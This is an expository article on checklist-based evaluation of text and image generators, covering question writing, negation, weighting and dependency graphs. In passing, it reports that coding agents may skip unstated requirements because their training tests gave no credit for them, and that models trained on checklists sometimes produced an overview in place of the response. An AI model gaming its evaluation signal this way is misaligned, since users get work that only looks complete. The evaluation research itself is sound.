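Elaboration makes overlap hard to avoid. A misspelled name is also a misspelled word, for example, so it fails both the seed question and the elaborated one. The filter is meant to remove questions that mean the same thing, but these two don't, so they may both survive and the checklist would count the mistake twice. Lee and colleagues did not directly measure how well the filter works, but they found closer agreement with human ratings after filtering, which they take as a sign that it helps.

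Once the questions are written, they can be reused for every summary in a collection with little extra work. But nine well-written hotel reviews would get full marks on a CheckEval checklist for fluency, even though the user asked for ten. Conversely, ten reviews full of spelling mistakes can meet all eight requirements on the INFOBENCH checklist.

### BinEval: questions from the task prompt

*Ask, Don't Judge* (June 2026) introduced BinEval, a Capital One method that has a model write all the questions. The model receives a task prompt, which is any text describing the task, such as instructions for summarizing a news article. It also receives a fixed meta-prompt with directions for turning any task prompt into questions. For a new task, the user changes only the task prompt.

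According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a blog summary of the method, the model first restates the task prompt as an explicit list of requirements, then splits each requirement into yes/no questions. It groups the questions under broader qualities such as coherence and fluency. Each quality's score is the share of its questions answered yes, and the overall score *S* is the share across all the questions.

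To compare *S* with human ratings on a scale from *a* to *b*, BinEval rescales it to *S* × (*b* − *a*) + *a*. On a 1-to-5 scale, a score of 0.75 becomes 0.75 × 4 + 1 = 4.

BinEval's questions depend on what the task prompt contains. If the prompt mostly describes good summaries, the questions should resemble CheckEval's. The hotel instruction already lists demands, so its questions should be closer to INFOBENCH's. BinEval writes out the requirements before generating questions, which lets a user inspect them first but adds another step where a requirement can be lost.

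An optional loop rewords the questions and prompts when BinEval's individual answers disagree with human ratings or with a stronger model. This didn't help with relevance, where BinEval is also weakest compared with ordinary ratings. NotesByLex suggests that a broad judgment such as relevance is hard to split into independent checks.

### One requirement or two?

The hotel instruction requires five positive reviews and five negative ones, and INFOBENCH checks this with a single question. If "atomic" is taken literally, there would be two questions, one asking whether five reviews are positive and the other whether five are negative.

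INFOBENCH's single question about the mix of reviews is a better choice here than separate questions about the positive and negative counts. Suppose a model writes six positive reviews and four negative ones and gets everything else right. With the single question it scores 7/8, or about 0.88. With two questions it fails both and scores 7/9, or about 0.78, which seems too harsh for one misplaced review. If all ten reviews are clearly positive or negative, the number of positive ones determines the number of negative ones, so the second question adds no information. It helps only when a review is lukewarm. For example, a text with five positive, four negative and one neutral review would pass one question and fail the other, scoring 8/9.

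Another of its questions, for an instruction to describe a landscape painting, is harder to defend. It asks whether the painting includes "at least two types of trees, a body of water, and a mountain range". A description that leaves out only the mountains gets a no, just like one that leaves out all three. Two experts had agreed that this question was atomic, so "atomic" leaves room for judgment. A practical test is whether one part can easily fail while the others pass. Trees, water and mountains can, so they should have separate questions.

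### Who decides what is helpful?

The instruction "Make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write hotel reviews" states its purpose, and INFOBENCH asks whether the questionnaire is helpful for that purpose. This keeps the user's own word, but the answerer has to decide what "helpful" means. The question writer could instead ask whether the questionnaire covers cleanliness, staff and price. People would agree more easily on the answers, but the question writer would then have decided what "helpful" means, and a good questionnaire that skips price would lose a point for something the user never mentioned.

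Such disagreement is common. Three experts answered INFOBENCH questions about the outputs of five models for 50 instructions. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, one expert disagreed with the other two for at least two of the five outputs. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness, but Qin and colleagues also attribute it to wording such as "around 250 words" and "an appealing title".

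In *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the same person writes the request and its checklist. That person knows what they meant, so the questions are more likely to match the intention. The writers also avoid prompts with ambiguous intentions, which makes the scores easier to trust but leaves out a kind of request that real users often make.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

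*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, classifies a requirement as explicit if the auditor can quote a clause of the prompt that states it, and as implicit otherwise. By this test, "each review is one sentence long" is explicit because the instruction contains the phrase "one-sentence hotel reviews". The requirement that the customers' numbers run from 1 to 10 in order is implicit, though most readers would expect it. A requirement can also be explicit but vague, as "helpful" is.

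People leave out of their instructions what they expect any reader to infer. A checklist limited to quotable requirements therefore misses things that users care about, but one that includes unstated expectations risks marking outputs down for not matching the question writer's own preferences. *TestJack* separates inferable requirements from these preferences by checking what models do without being told. If most models satisfy an implicit requirement, it must be possible to infer it from the prompt. *TestJack* acknowledges that the models' failure to satisfy a requirement doesn't show that it can't be inferred. Coding agents may understand an unstated requirement and skip it because the tests they trained on gave no credit for it.

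INFOBENCH checks only explicit intentions, not whether a text is true or harmful, so ten reviews that accuse a real hotel of having bedbugs could score 1.0. Unstated requirements matter even more when a model acts on a user's behalf. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models as agents in 205 simulated scenarios. The requests looked simple, but a good solution also had to account for things like privacy, accessibility or the risk of serious damage. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

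The easiest requirement to overlook is the task itself. INFOBENCH's first hotel question is whether the text includes hotel reviews at all. Many instruction-following tests check only the added conditions, and *LIFT* (2026) criticizes them for not checking whether the model did the task. Viswanathan and colleagues found that models they trained to satisfy checklists sometimes produced a high-level overview of a response instead of the response. *Video-IFBench* (2026), which tests instructions about videos, first checks that the response addresses every required task and only then counts the other checklist items.

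### Instruction-following checklists in 2025 and 2026

INFOBENCH's original scores are now mainly of historical interest. Of the six models tested in 2024, a version of GPT-4 had the highest DRFR, at 89.4%, and Vicuna-13B had the lowest, at 78.4%. All six did worst on number and linguistic requirements.

Researchers still use INFOBENCH's instructions and its ratio, DRFR. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests judge models, takes 21 of its instructions from INFOBENCH. *VCG-Bench* (Su, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts DRFR to editing diagrams stored as code. It turns an edit such as "change the decision node from red to blue" into yes/no questions, which the answerer checks in the code instead of the picture to avoid misreading the image. The 12 models tested met 88.7% to 94.1% of the requirements.

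Because models now meet most individual requirements, newer benchmarks use longer requests and report how often a response meets every requirement. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts, many of them conversations in which an instruction from an early turn still applies at the end. Its checklists contain up to 20 items, and a response passes only if it satisfies all of them. GPT-5 had the best score in late 2025, averaging 77.9% across the three categories of prompt. That score reflects the choice of prompts as much as the model's ability, because He and colleagues kept only prompts on which a model had failed.

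*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent of these benchmarks. Xu and colleagues took requests from INFOBENCH and two other collections, used a language model to remove the original conditions, and spread new ones over several turns of a conversation. The new conditions concern form, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, and programs check them. Xu and colleagues kept a conversation only if a strong model met every condition at least once in eight tries, so all the conversations can be solved. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every condition in 48.4% of them.

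The other half of ComplexIF is closer to INFOBENCH. It has 1,471 tasks with an average of 6.8 checklist items on matters such as tone, audience and scope. Language models judge most items and programs check the rest. On average, the 14 models satisfied 90.6% of the items, about the same share as GPT-4 managed on INFOBENCH's easier requests in 2024. But individual models satisfied every item in only 53.0% to 76.5% of the tasks. The average pass rate fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three items to 28.3% for those with 15 to 20, although the share of individual items satisfied stayed between 84% and 93%. Stronger models have come out since Xu and colleagues ran these tests, so current figures are probably higher.

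## Errors in the questions

A checklist can contain errors before anyone uses it to judge an output. The image whose only mismatch with the prompt is a red motorcycle scores 0.80 on the five handmade questions. The table below uses that same image and changes only the checklist, one error at a time.

| Error | Change to the checklist | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Compound question | "Is there a blue motorcycle?" replaces the separate questions about the motorcycle and its colour | 3/4, or 0.75 |
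| Missing detail | No question covers the colour | 4/4, or 1.00 |
| Invented detail | An extra question asks whether the motorcycle has a rider, and it has none | 4/6, or 0.67 |
| Duplicate | "What colour is the motorcycle?" joins "Is the motorcycle blue?" | 4/6, or 0.67 |
| Question no one can settle | "Is the image highly detailed?" joins the list | 0.67 or 0.83, depending on the answerer |
| Wrong expected answer | The prompt now adds "with no rider", but the checklist expects yes to "Is there a rider?" | 4/6, or 0.67, instead of 5/6 |

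Several errors lead to the same number, so the score can't show which one occurred.

The effect of an error also depends on the image. If the motorcycle is blue and the picture is otherwise flawless, a compound question, a missing detail or a duplicate does no harm, because every answer is still yes. The other three errors can lower the score of a perfect image, so they matter more as image models improve. On the DSG benchmark, the best system that Ban and colleagues tested in 2026 scores about 0.95. Some of the missing 0.05 probably comes from bad questions or wrong answers rather than from flaws in the images.

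### What people found when they checked

Hu and colleagues had people review 1,000 of the question-answer pairs that passed TIFA's filter. The reviewers judged seven (0.7%) unreasonable, for instance because none of the answer choices was correct. This review covers only some of the errors in the table, because a reviewer who sees one question at a time can't notice that another question repeats it or that no question mentions the chipped paint.

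Cho and colleagues looked at whole checklists. People first wrote down the facts in each prompt as tuples, and experts then matched the generated questions to those facts. This gives two measures:

- Precision is the share of questions that match a fact in the prompt. Invented details lower it.
- Recall is the share of facts that some question covers. Missing details lower it.

A motorcycle checklist that covers all five facts and adds a question about a rider has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 5/5. One that omits the colour and adds nothing has a precision of 4/4 and a recall of 4/5.

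Three experts did the matching for 30 prompts. DSG's questions had a precision of 92.2% and a recall of 100%. When GPT-3.5 did the same job for all 160 prompts in the collection, it put precision at 98.3% and recall at 96.0%. Cho and colleagues report these two measures for DSG alone, so they don't show whether DSG misses or invents fewer details than TIFA does. They do compare the methods on how many questions are atomic and how many are unique:

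| | DSG | TIFA | VQ²A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic questions, 30 prompts, experts | 96.5% | 78.5% | 3.9% |
| Unique questions, 30 prompts, experts | 97.5% | 65.4% | 89.5% |
| Unique questions, 160 prompts, GPT-3.5 | 90.5% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

Thirty prompts is a small sample, about 190 questions at TIFA's average of 6.3 per prompt, so the 78.5% has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. DSG's 18-point lead on atomic questions is too large to be luck. Its perfect recall is less certain, because GPT-3.5 judged that the questions in the larger set missed some facts, though it may have overlooked a few matches. The prompts also come from TIFA's benchmark, where they average only about ten words, and the reference facts follow DSG's tuple format. Both probably favour DSG, and its recall could be much lower on a paragraph-long prompt.

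On uniqueness, DSG leads TIFA by 32 points when the experts judge the questions and by 17 when GPT-3.5 does. Only the experts judged whether the questions were atomic, because Cho and colleagues found that language models could not do this reliably.

Some of the errors counted in these figures are matters of taste. For "A table topped with bags of luggage and purses", DSG generates a question about whether the purses are on the table, which the human annotators had left implicit. For two wheels "one behind the other", it generates separate questions about the front and back wheels, which the annotators treated as one thing. These questions lower DSG's precision even though the prompts support them. For giraffes gathered in "their enclosure", however, DSG generates a question about whether the enclosure belongs to the giraffes, which is a real fault because no picture can show this.

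TIFA's uniqueness is low mostly because many elements get two questions. The average prompt has 4.3 elements and 6.3 questions, so 68% of the questions are unique if every question after the first about an element counts as a duplicate. The experts' figure was 65.4%. Duplicates can make an image lose points several times for one error, as in one of the examples that Hu and colleagues wrote for GPT-3 to imitate. The prompt is a man posing for a selfie in a jacket and bow tie, and three of its ten questions are whether the man is taking a selfie, what type of photo he is taking, and whether he is posing for the selfie. An ordinary portrait of the same man in the same clothes gets only one thing wrong, but it fails all three questions and scores at most 0.7.

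VQ²A, by contrast, produces few duplicates, but hardly any of its questions are atomic. One of its questions is "A human is right to what?" Anything to the left of the person is a reasonable answer, so an answerer can be correct about the picture without giving the expected answer, and the image then loses a mark because the question was badly written.

For text, XIFBench's reviewers audited a tenth of the instructions, which gives an estimate of how many errors remain. *IF-RewardBench* has people revise the checklists, which removes the errors they notice but takes much more work per question.

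### Losing track of who does what

Questions can cover every detail in a prompt and still miss its meaning. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. For the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", ChatGPT followed DSG's procedure and generated questions including "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?", which Lin and colleagues call nonsensical.

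The more serious problem is that the question "is the someone happy?" doesn't specify which person it means. The prompt, from Winoground, describes a happy person on the phone and an angry person sitting down, and Winoground pairs it with a second caption that swaps their moods. Both matching pictures contain a happy person, so the answer is yes for either one if any happy person counts. The checklist needs a question that ties the mood to the action, such as "Is the person on the phone happy?"

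The angry caller example also produced a wrong expected answer. VQ², a metric that uses VQ²A to write its questions, generated "who talks with angrily on the phone?" with the expected answer "someone". If an answerer looks at the picture and correctly replies "a man", the image loses the mark.

Lin and colleagues chose these examples to show the need for their rival method, which asks a single question about the whole prompt. They write that nonsensical questions are common but give no rate. Their criticism also applies less to newer models that write questions. When Ramos and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write questions directly from the caption, the two captions in a Winoground pair got identical checklists only 0.5% of the time, compared with 13% when it wrote tuples first. Writing questions directly also lowered the average overlap between the two checklists from 0.44 to 0.27, where 1 means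 they share every question.

### Questions no one can settle

Some questions are clear but have no answer that people would agree on. Cho and colleagues found two causes in prompts from real users of image generators. One is subjectivity, as in "is the cyberpunk city highly detailed?" or "is the art elegant?" The other is specialist knowledge. Many people can't say whether a picture is in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and hardly anyone can answer "is this image 8k" by looking. 8K is a resolution of about 7,680 by 4,320 pixels, which a viewer would have to read from the file, though people who type it into a prompt often just want a sharp picture.

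These questions can change a score greatly. On plain captions, images from the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 88.1% when Google's PaLI model answered the questions and 80.1% when people did. On the prompts from real users, the scores were 89.7% and 46.9% respectively. Cho and colleagues attribute this second gap to subjectivity and missing knowledge. PaLI's tendency to answer yes must also have contributed, but it would matter less if the questions had obvious answers.

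Errors in the questions often start with the prompt. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a study built on 1,600 prompts from graphic designers, criticizes an earlier benchmark for using ChatGPT-written prompts with phrases such as "a natural symbol of rebirth and renewal". Viewers may disagree about whether a butterfly symbolizes renewal, so the designers were told to avoid such language. This makes the benchmark more reliable, but it doesn't help someone who has to evaluate images for whatever prompts users submit.

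For those prompts the question writer has to choose between two errors: asking about "highly detailed", which gets an arbitrary answer, or leaving out something that the user requested. DEPICT, the method of Ramos and colleagues, mostly makes the second error, because it prohibits questions about mood, style and quality. In borderline cases, however, its instructions tell the model to keep a doubtful question, since too few questions is the worse failure. DEPICT can tolerate doubtful questions because it later reduces the weight of those that the prompt doesn't settle.

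### When the right answer is no

DSG counts yes as the correct answer to every question, as do many later metrics. This works as long as every question is about something the image should show. But for "a room with no elephant", a question writer may well ask "Is there an elephant?" The correct answer is then no, so the metric gives the point to an image with an elephant instead of a faithful one.

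DEPICT works out the expected answer by putting each question to the model twice. The first time, the model sees the image. The second time, it sees only the prompt and says what a correct image should show. Both times DEPICT reads the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" and doesn't force a choice. Let *v* be the probability of yes from the image and *t* the probability of yes from the text, with *v̄* and *t̄* for the two probabilities of no. Ramos and colleagues compare three ways to score a question:

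- Faith: *a* = *v*
- Confirm: *a* = *v* × *t*
- Agree: *a* = *v* × *t* + *v̄* × *t̄*

Faith uses only the image answer, so it still assumes that yes is right. Confirm gives a high score only if the image and the text both point to yes. Agree also gives a high score if both point to no. It is the chance that two answers match when one is drawn at random from each pair of probabilities.

Suppose that for "Is there an elephant?" the model gives yes a probability of 0.05 from the text. For an image of an empty room it gives yes 0.04. If yes and no are the only possible answers, the probabilities of no are 0.95 and 0.96, and

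Agree = 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.002 + 0.912 = 0.914.

The next table adds an image that does contain an elephant, for which the model gives yes 0.96.

| Image | Faith | Confirm | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room (correct) | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.914 |
| Room with an elephant (wrong) | 0.96 | 0.048 | 0.086 |

Faith wrongly scores the image with the elephant above the empty room. Confirm also scores the elephant image slightly higher, but both scores are near zero because no image can score above the 0.05 from the text. Only Agree scores the empty room higher.

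#### The effect on accuracy

Ramos and colleagues compared the rules on the same questions, using Qwen3.5-27B to answer them each time. NegBench, which has four captions for each of 5,914 photographs, is the most direct test.

| Rule | NegBench | GenAI-Bench: Spearman's ρ with human ratings | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 19.1% | 0.546 | 64.8% |
| Confirm | 66.4% | 0.624 | 64.0% |
| Agree | 88.3% | 0.668 | 65.0% |
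| Agree with weighting | 88.3% | 0.671 | 65.8% |

Faith does worse than the 25% expected from guessing because a wrong expected answer consistently favours the wrong caption. When the correct caption is a plain negation, such as "a kitchen with no people", Faith picks it only 2.6% of the time, compared with 87.0% for Agree. Faith also does badly when the correct caption contains no negation (48.3%, compared with 91.2% for Agree), probably because the false captions do contain negations. A false caption saying that a kitchen has no table leads to the question "Is there a table?" and gets a full mark when the table is there. Confirm does not reward such false captions, which probably accounts for much of its improvement over Faith.

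A better answerer doesn't solve this. Across six models for which the paper breaks down the results, Faith picks the correct negated caption 1.8% to 10.4% of the time, compared with 80.8% to 89.4% for Agree.

Ramos and colleagues report that the right answer is no for 87% of the questions for NegBench's plain negations, but for only 3.0% for GenAI-Bench and 0.1% for the 160 TIFA prompts. As expected, the correlation with human ratings barely changes on the TIFA prompts, from 0.762 under Faith to 0.763 under Agree with weighting. The improvement on GenAI-Bench is surprisingly large for 3% of the questions, but the checklists there average only 5.5 questions, so a single wrong expected answer can lower a faithful image's score by almost a fifth. On the GenAI-Bench prompts that contain a negation, Faith's correlation with human ratings is only 0.062.

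The new rule doesn't help on every dataset. In RichHF-18K, another set of images with human ratings, the correct answer is "no" for 4.0% of the questions, yet the correlation fell from 0.636 with Faith to 0.612 with Agree and weighting. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

#### Can the model read the prompt?

Agree replaces a fixed assumption with a model's interpretation of the prompt, which can also be wrong. Ramos and colleagues tested these interpretations on NegBench captions that contain a negation, using a parser to identify what each caption described as present or absent. The model's output was yes for all 3,042 questions about things that should be present and no for 92.1% of the 9,454 questions about things that should be absent.

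Of the remaining 747 answers, 443 were also correct. In these cases the question writer had ignored the instruction to phrase questions positively and had written something like "Is there no person in the image?", to which the right answer is yes. This leaves 304 apparent errors, or 3.2%, and the parser may have caused some of them. A simple rule that expects no whenever the prompt contains a negation would have marked the 443 answers wrongly, but Agree adapts to the wording of the question.

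DEPICT uses the same model to answer from the prompt and from the image, which can hide errors. If the model tends to associate kitchens with sinks, it may answer that the prompt calls for a sink and that the image shows one, even when the image has none. Because the two answers agree, the image's score goes up incorrectly. Ramos and colleagues suggest using different models for the image and the text, but this requires the user to run two models.

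The second answer adds little time. On GenAI-Bench, scoring one image takes 0.443 seconds with Agree and 0.362 with Faith, and most of that time goes to writing the questions in both cases. DEPICT can also reuse the text answers for every image made from the same prompt.

#### Weighting doubtful questions

The text answers also show how firmly the prompt settles each question. DEPICT gives a question the weight

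*w* = |*t* − *t̄*|,

which is close to 1 if the prompt clearly implies yes or no, and close to 0 if it leaves the matter open. The checklist score is then the weighted average Σ*wa* / Σ*w*.

Suppose the checklist for "a room with no elephant" has these three questions, with made-up probabilities:

| Question | Text yes | Image yes | Agree | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a room? | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
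| Is there an elephant? | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Is the room well lit? | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

The third question is about an invented detail, because the prompt doesn't mention the light. The question's Agree score stays between 0.45 and 0.55 whatever the image shows. In a plain average, this lowers a faithful image's score to 0.80. With the weights, the image scores 0.91.

In practice, the gain from weighting is small. Ramos and colleagues compared DEPICT with and without it on 11 models and five benchmarks. Weighting improved 36 of the 55 results, worsened 10 and left 9 roughly unchanged, with an average gain of 0.25 points out of 100. It has little effect because the prompt leaves at most 1.4% of Qwen3.5-27B's questions undecided on any of the benchmarks. It also can't help with a missing detail, or with a question that the model answers confidently and wrongly from the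 text.

Deleting doubtful questions worked less well than keeping them. When Ramos and colleagues removed questions before scoring and used no weights, the correlation on GenAI-Bench fell from 0.668 to 0.642 and Winoground accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.7%. The filter evidently discarded useful questions. TIFA may still have been right to filter GPT-3's questions in 2023, when question writers made more mistakes, but a filter from that time may now do more harm than good.

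### A second question writer

Researchers can't list every error in a benchmark with thousands of questions, but they can have another model write a new set of questions and see whether the results change. Ban and colleagues did this for the 310 prompts of Arena-T2I Hard, replacing Gemini-3-Pro's questions with GPT-5.4's. Gemini-3-Flash answered both sets of questions about images from the same 11 systems. The comparison covers the 243 prompts for which both sets produced scores.

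Every system scored lower with GPT-5.4's questions, by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved by more than one rank. Two neighbouring pairs changed places, including the top two:

| System | Rank and score, Gemini-3-Pro's questions | Rank and score, GPT-5.4's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 1st, 0.866 | 2nd, 0.802 |
| Grok Imagine | 2nd, 0.850 | 1st, 0.803 |
| Wan 2.6 | 5th, 0.770 | 6th, 0.683 |
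| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 6th, 0.762 | 5th, 0.714 |

The other seven kept their ranks, which gives a Spearman's ρ of 0.982 between the two rankings.

Ban and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the length of GPT-5.4's checklists, which have about four times as many questions. But the score is a proportion, so adding equally hard questions wouldn't lower it. GPT-5.4's additional questions must be harder on average, presumably because they cover finer details that image models often get wrong.

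An absolute score therefore means little without its checklist. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 0.802 with GPT-5.4's questions, almost the same as the third-ranked system's 0.801 with Gemini's questions. A reader comparing scores from two papers with different question writers could easily mistake the best system for the third best. A score of 0.866 also does not mean that the system delivers 87% of what users ask for.

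Rankings are much more stable, at least when the systems' scores are far apart. These 11 systems scored from 0.518 to 0.866 on Gemini's questions, and the two pairs that changed places had been only 0.016 and 0.008 apart. A lead of a point or two on such a leaderboard may depend on who wrote the questions. The test also can't detect errors that both models make when writing questions, such as omitting details like the exact width of a margin.

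The two checklists agree less on individual prompts. When Ban and colleagues compared the scores of the 11 systems one prompt at a time, the average correlation between the checklists was only about 0.67. Averaging over 243 prompts evens out most of these differences, but that doesn't help a user picking the best of several images for a single prompt or a developer training a model on each image's score, since both depend on one checklist at a time.

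## Questions that depend on other questions

A checklist with no faulty questions can still give a misleading score if the scorer treats every answer separately. The five motorcycle questions are all sound, but "Is the motorcycle blue?" makes sense only if the picture has a motorcycle. The arrows in DSG's graph record these dependencies. Cho and colleagues define one statement as the parent of another if the first has to be true before the second can be considered.

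Two questions can be about the same scene without depending on each other. A viewer can judge whether the paint is chipped even if the picture has no motorcycle, so the questions about the paint and the motorcycle are independent.

Cho and colleagues also checked the arrows in their graphs. Three experts accepted every pair of parent and dependent question for 30 prompts, and an automatic check accepted 99% of the pairs for 160 prompts. The automatic check only tested whether the dependent question mentions what its parent is about. Neither check covered missing arrows. Without an arrow from question 1 to question 5, for example, an image with no motorcycle could still get a mark for how the motorcycle is parked.

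### Contradictory answers

VQA models do give such contradictory answers. For the prompt "A car playing soccer, digital art", a model answered no to "is there a car?" and yes to "is the car playing soccer?" Other examples in Cho and colleagues' appendix include answers that there is no man but the man is surfing, and that there is no cube but the cube is made of denim. These contradictions were more common with weaker image generators, which leave out objects more often.

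The wording probably contributes. "Is the car playing soccer?" assumes there is a car, and if something in the picture is playing soccer, the model may respond to that. Cho and colleagues blame the procedure, because the question shouldn't be asked once it's known that there is no car.

### False, or neither true nor false?

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for more than a century. They disagree about whether "the present king of France is bald" is false, given that France has no king. Bertrand Russell argued in "On Denoting" (1905) that it is. He analyzed the sentence as a combination of three claims: France has a king, it has only one, and he is bald. The first claim is false, so the whole sentence is false.

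P. F. Strawson disagreed in "On Referring" (1950), arguing that a speaker who uses the sentence takes the king's existence for granted and doesn't assert it. In his view, if there is no king, the sentence is neither true nor false.

"The motorcycle is blue" raises the same problem when the image has no motorcycle. The image gets no mark for colour on either Russell's view or Strawson's. On Russell's view the statement is false and the image fails the question, while on Strawson's the question does not arise and the scorer should leave it out of the count.

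When the expected answer to a question is "no", an image can pass just because the object is missing. Suppose the prompt asks for a motorcycle with no rider, and the checklist asks "Does the motorcycle have a rider?" If the image has no motorcycle, a scorer who fills in "no" gives it credit for a riderless motorcycle. The scorer has to record a failure instead, whatever the expected answer is. DSG avoids this problem only because it always expects "yes".

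### Three scores for one image

Suppose an image shows the doors with their chipped paint but no motorcycle, and the answerer answers no only to question 1. Cho and colleagues compare three ways of handling the two questions that depend on question 1.

| Question | Answer | Ignore dependencies | Count dependents as no | Drop dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a motorcycle? | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
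| Is the motorcycle blue? | yes | 1 | 0 | dropped |
| Are there doors? | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the paint on the doors chipped? | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the motorcycle parked by the doors? | yes | 1 | 0 | dropped |
| Score | | 4/5, or 0.80 | 2/5, or 0.40 | 2/3, or 0.67 |

Ignoring the dependencies is hard to defend here, because it gives this image, which is missing its main subject, the same score as one where only the motorcycle's colour is wrong.

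A consistent answerer would also have answered no to questions 2 and 5, and the image would score 0.40 even without the graph. DSG's standard rule, which counts dependent questions as no, therefore changes the score only when the answers are inconsistent. Dropping those questions instead changes the score whether or not the answers are consistent.

Dropping can also reward an image for leaving things out. An image with a red motorcycle far from the doors fails questions 2 and 5 and scores 0.60, below the 0.67 for an image with no motorcycle at all. But dropping is the better choice for measuring a single skill. Suppose a generator draws 60 of 100 requested objects and gives 54 of them the right colour. It scores 54% on colour if missing objects count as colour failures, and 90% if their colour questions are dropped. The 90% better describes how well it handles colour.

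### Does the graph bring scores closer to human judgments?

Cho and colleagues tested the three treatments with three VQA models. They measured the correlation between checklist scores and Likert ratings, and how often the models' answers to individual questions matched the raters' answers.

| Answerer and measure | Ignore | Count as no | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLI: Spearman's ρ | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.561 |
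| mPLUG-large: Spearman's ρ | 0.464 | 0.463 | 0.462 |
| InstructBLIP: Spearman's ρ | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.437 |
| PaLI: per-question match | 65.2% | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| mPLUG-large: per-question match | 64.7% | 72.1% | 69.9% |
| InstructBLIP: per-question match | 64.0% | 70.4% | 68.4% |

Counting dependent questions as "no" barely changes the correlation but raises the per-question match by 6 to 9 points. Cho and colleagues take the higher match as a sign that people implicitly consider dependencies when they answer.

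Cho and colleagues explicitly asked raters to mark invalid questions and answer only the valid ones. In their example, asking whether a motorbike is red is invalid if there is no motorbike. They don't explain how they counted "invalid" marks in the match figures, which affects what the gain means.

Take the image without a motorcycle again. A rater answers no to question 1 and yes to questions 3 and 4, and marks questions 2 and 5 as invalid. There are three obvious ways to compare these labels with the model's answers:

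- If "invalid" becomes "no", the model's raw answers match the rater on three of five questions, and DSG's rule raises this to five of five.
- If the comparison leaves out invalid questions, both versions match on three of three.
- If "invalid" is a label of its own that a yes or no can't match, both versions match on three of five.

DSG's rule has an advantage here only if the study counted invalid marks as "no" answers. The 8.6-point gain for PaLI therefore suggests that the study did so. In that case, the human labels and the scoring rule follow the same convention, and much of the gain results from that.

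The higher match mostly reflects what the raters were told to do, so it is weak evidence that the score comes closer to people's view of the whole image. The Likert correlation tests that more directly and shows no clear benefit. The rule can still be right, since a rater who calls the colour question invalid surely doesn't think the image has earned a mark for its colour.

Part of the reason may be that an image without its main subject has already lost the mark for question 1 and tends to rank low, so taking away more marks barely changes the ranking or Spearman's ρ. The two measures also come from different images, since the correlations cover TIFA's 160 prompts with five older generators and the match figures cover all of DSG-1k with three newer ones.

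### The cost of one wrong no

Scoring with the graph relies on a correct answer to the parent question. If the answerer overlooks a motorcycle that is in the image, the image fails questions 1, 2 and 5 and scores 0.40, as it would if the motorcycle were missing.

Suppose the answerer wrongly says no to 5% of the questions whose right answer is yes, and its mistakes are independent. This rate is realistic, because the accuracy figures Ban and colleagues report for the two better judge models in their 2026 comparison imply roughly 2% to 5%. For a perfect motorcycle image, the chances are as follows.

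| Question | Questions that must all get a yes | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Motorcycle | 1 | 95% |
| 2. Blue | 1, 2 | 90.25% |
| 3. Doors | 3 | 95% |
| 4. Chipped paint | 3, 4 | 90.25% |
| 5. Parked by the doors | 1, 3, 5 | 85.7% |

The average score is 0.912, compared with 0.95 if the scorer ignores dependencies and 0.937 if the scorer drops dependents. The loss is small on average but concentrated in a few images. A false no to question 1 or question 3 gives three questions a score of zero, and the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Nearly one perfect image in ten therefore scores 0.40 or less. With dependencies ignored, a score that low would require three separate mistakes on the same image, which happens about once in 900 images.

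Correct images are more likely to fail questions in larger graphs, because a question passes only if it and every question it depends on get a yes. Suppose the model wrongly answers no 5% of the time, independently for each question. On a perfect image, the last question in a chain of five then fails 23% of the time, and a question with ten parents has a 40% chance of failing because of its parents alone.

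These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because real mistakes aren't independent. An answerer that can't see the motorcycle would probably also say no to the question about its colour, and then the graph adds no error. Some answerers also say yes too readily. The weakest judge for which Ban and colleagues give details wrongly said no to only about 1% of the questions that deserved a yes, but yes to about half of those that deserved a no. With such a judge, counting dependent questions as no after a no to their parent removes far more undeserved marks than deserved ones. It can't help when the undeserved yes is to the parent question.

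False noes lower every generator's score, but averaging over a whole benchmark smooths them out. They do more harm when someone uses the scores to choose among a few images.

### Dependencies in Arena-T2I Hard

Ban and colleagues apply the strict rule in *Arena-T2I Hard*. Scoring starts with the questions that have no parents and works down the graph. If any parent has failed, the dependent question gets zero, and that zero counts as a failure for the next level, so one "no" can fail every question below it. The judge may also answer "irrelevant", which counts as zero.

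In principle, skipping questions saves model calls. But by default, the judge receives all the questions for an image in one call, so the graph can only override answers the judge has already given. DSG's published pseudocode works the same way.

The benchmark's graphs are up to five levels deep, and one question can have as many as ten parents. In Ban and colleagues' training prompts, only about seven of the roughly 18 questions per prompt have no parent. The average prompt has a question that about six others directly depend on. A wrong "no" to that question fails about seven questions and removes roughly 40% of the score. In the most extreme case, 52 questions depend directly on one parent.

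Despite this risk, the graph seems to help in training. Ban and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score well on a checklist and on a separate model of human preferences. They trained a second version with the same questions but no dependencies. Gemini-3-Flash compared the two versions' images for 1,000 new prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The version trained without dependencies won 45.8% of the comparisons, and removing the dependencies hurt performance more than any other change to the questions that they tested.

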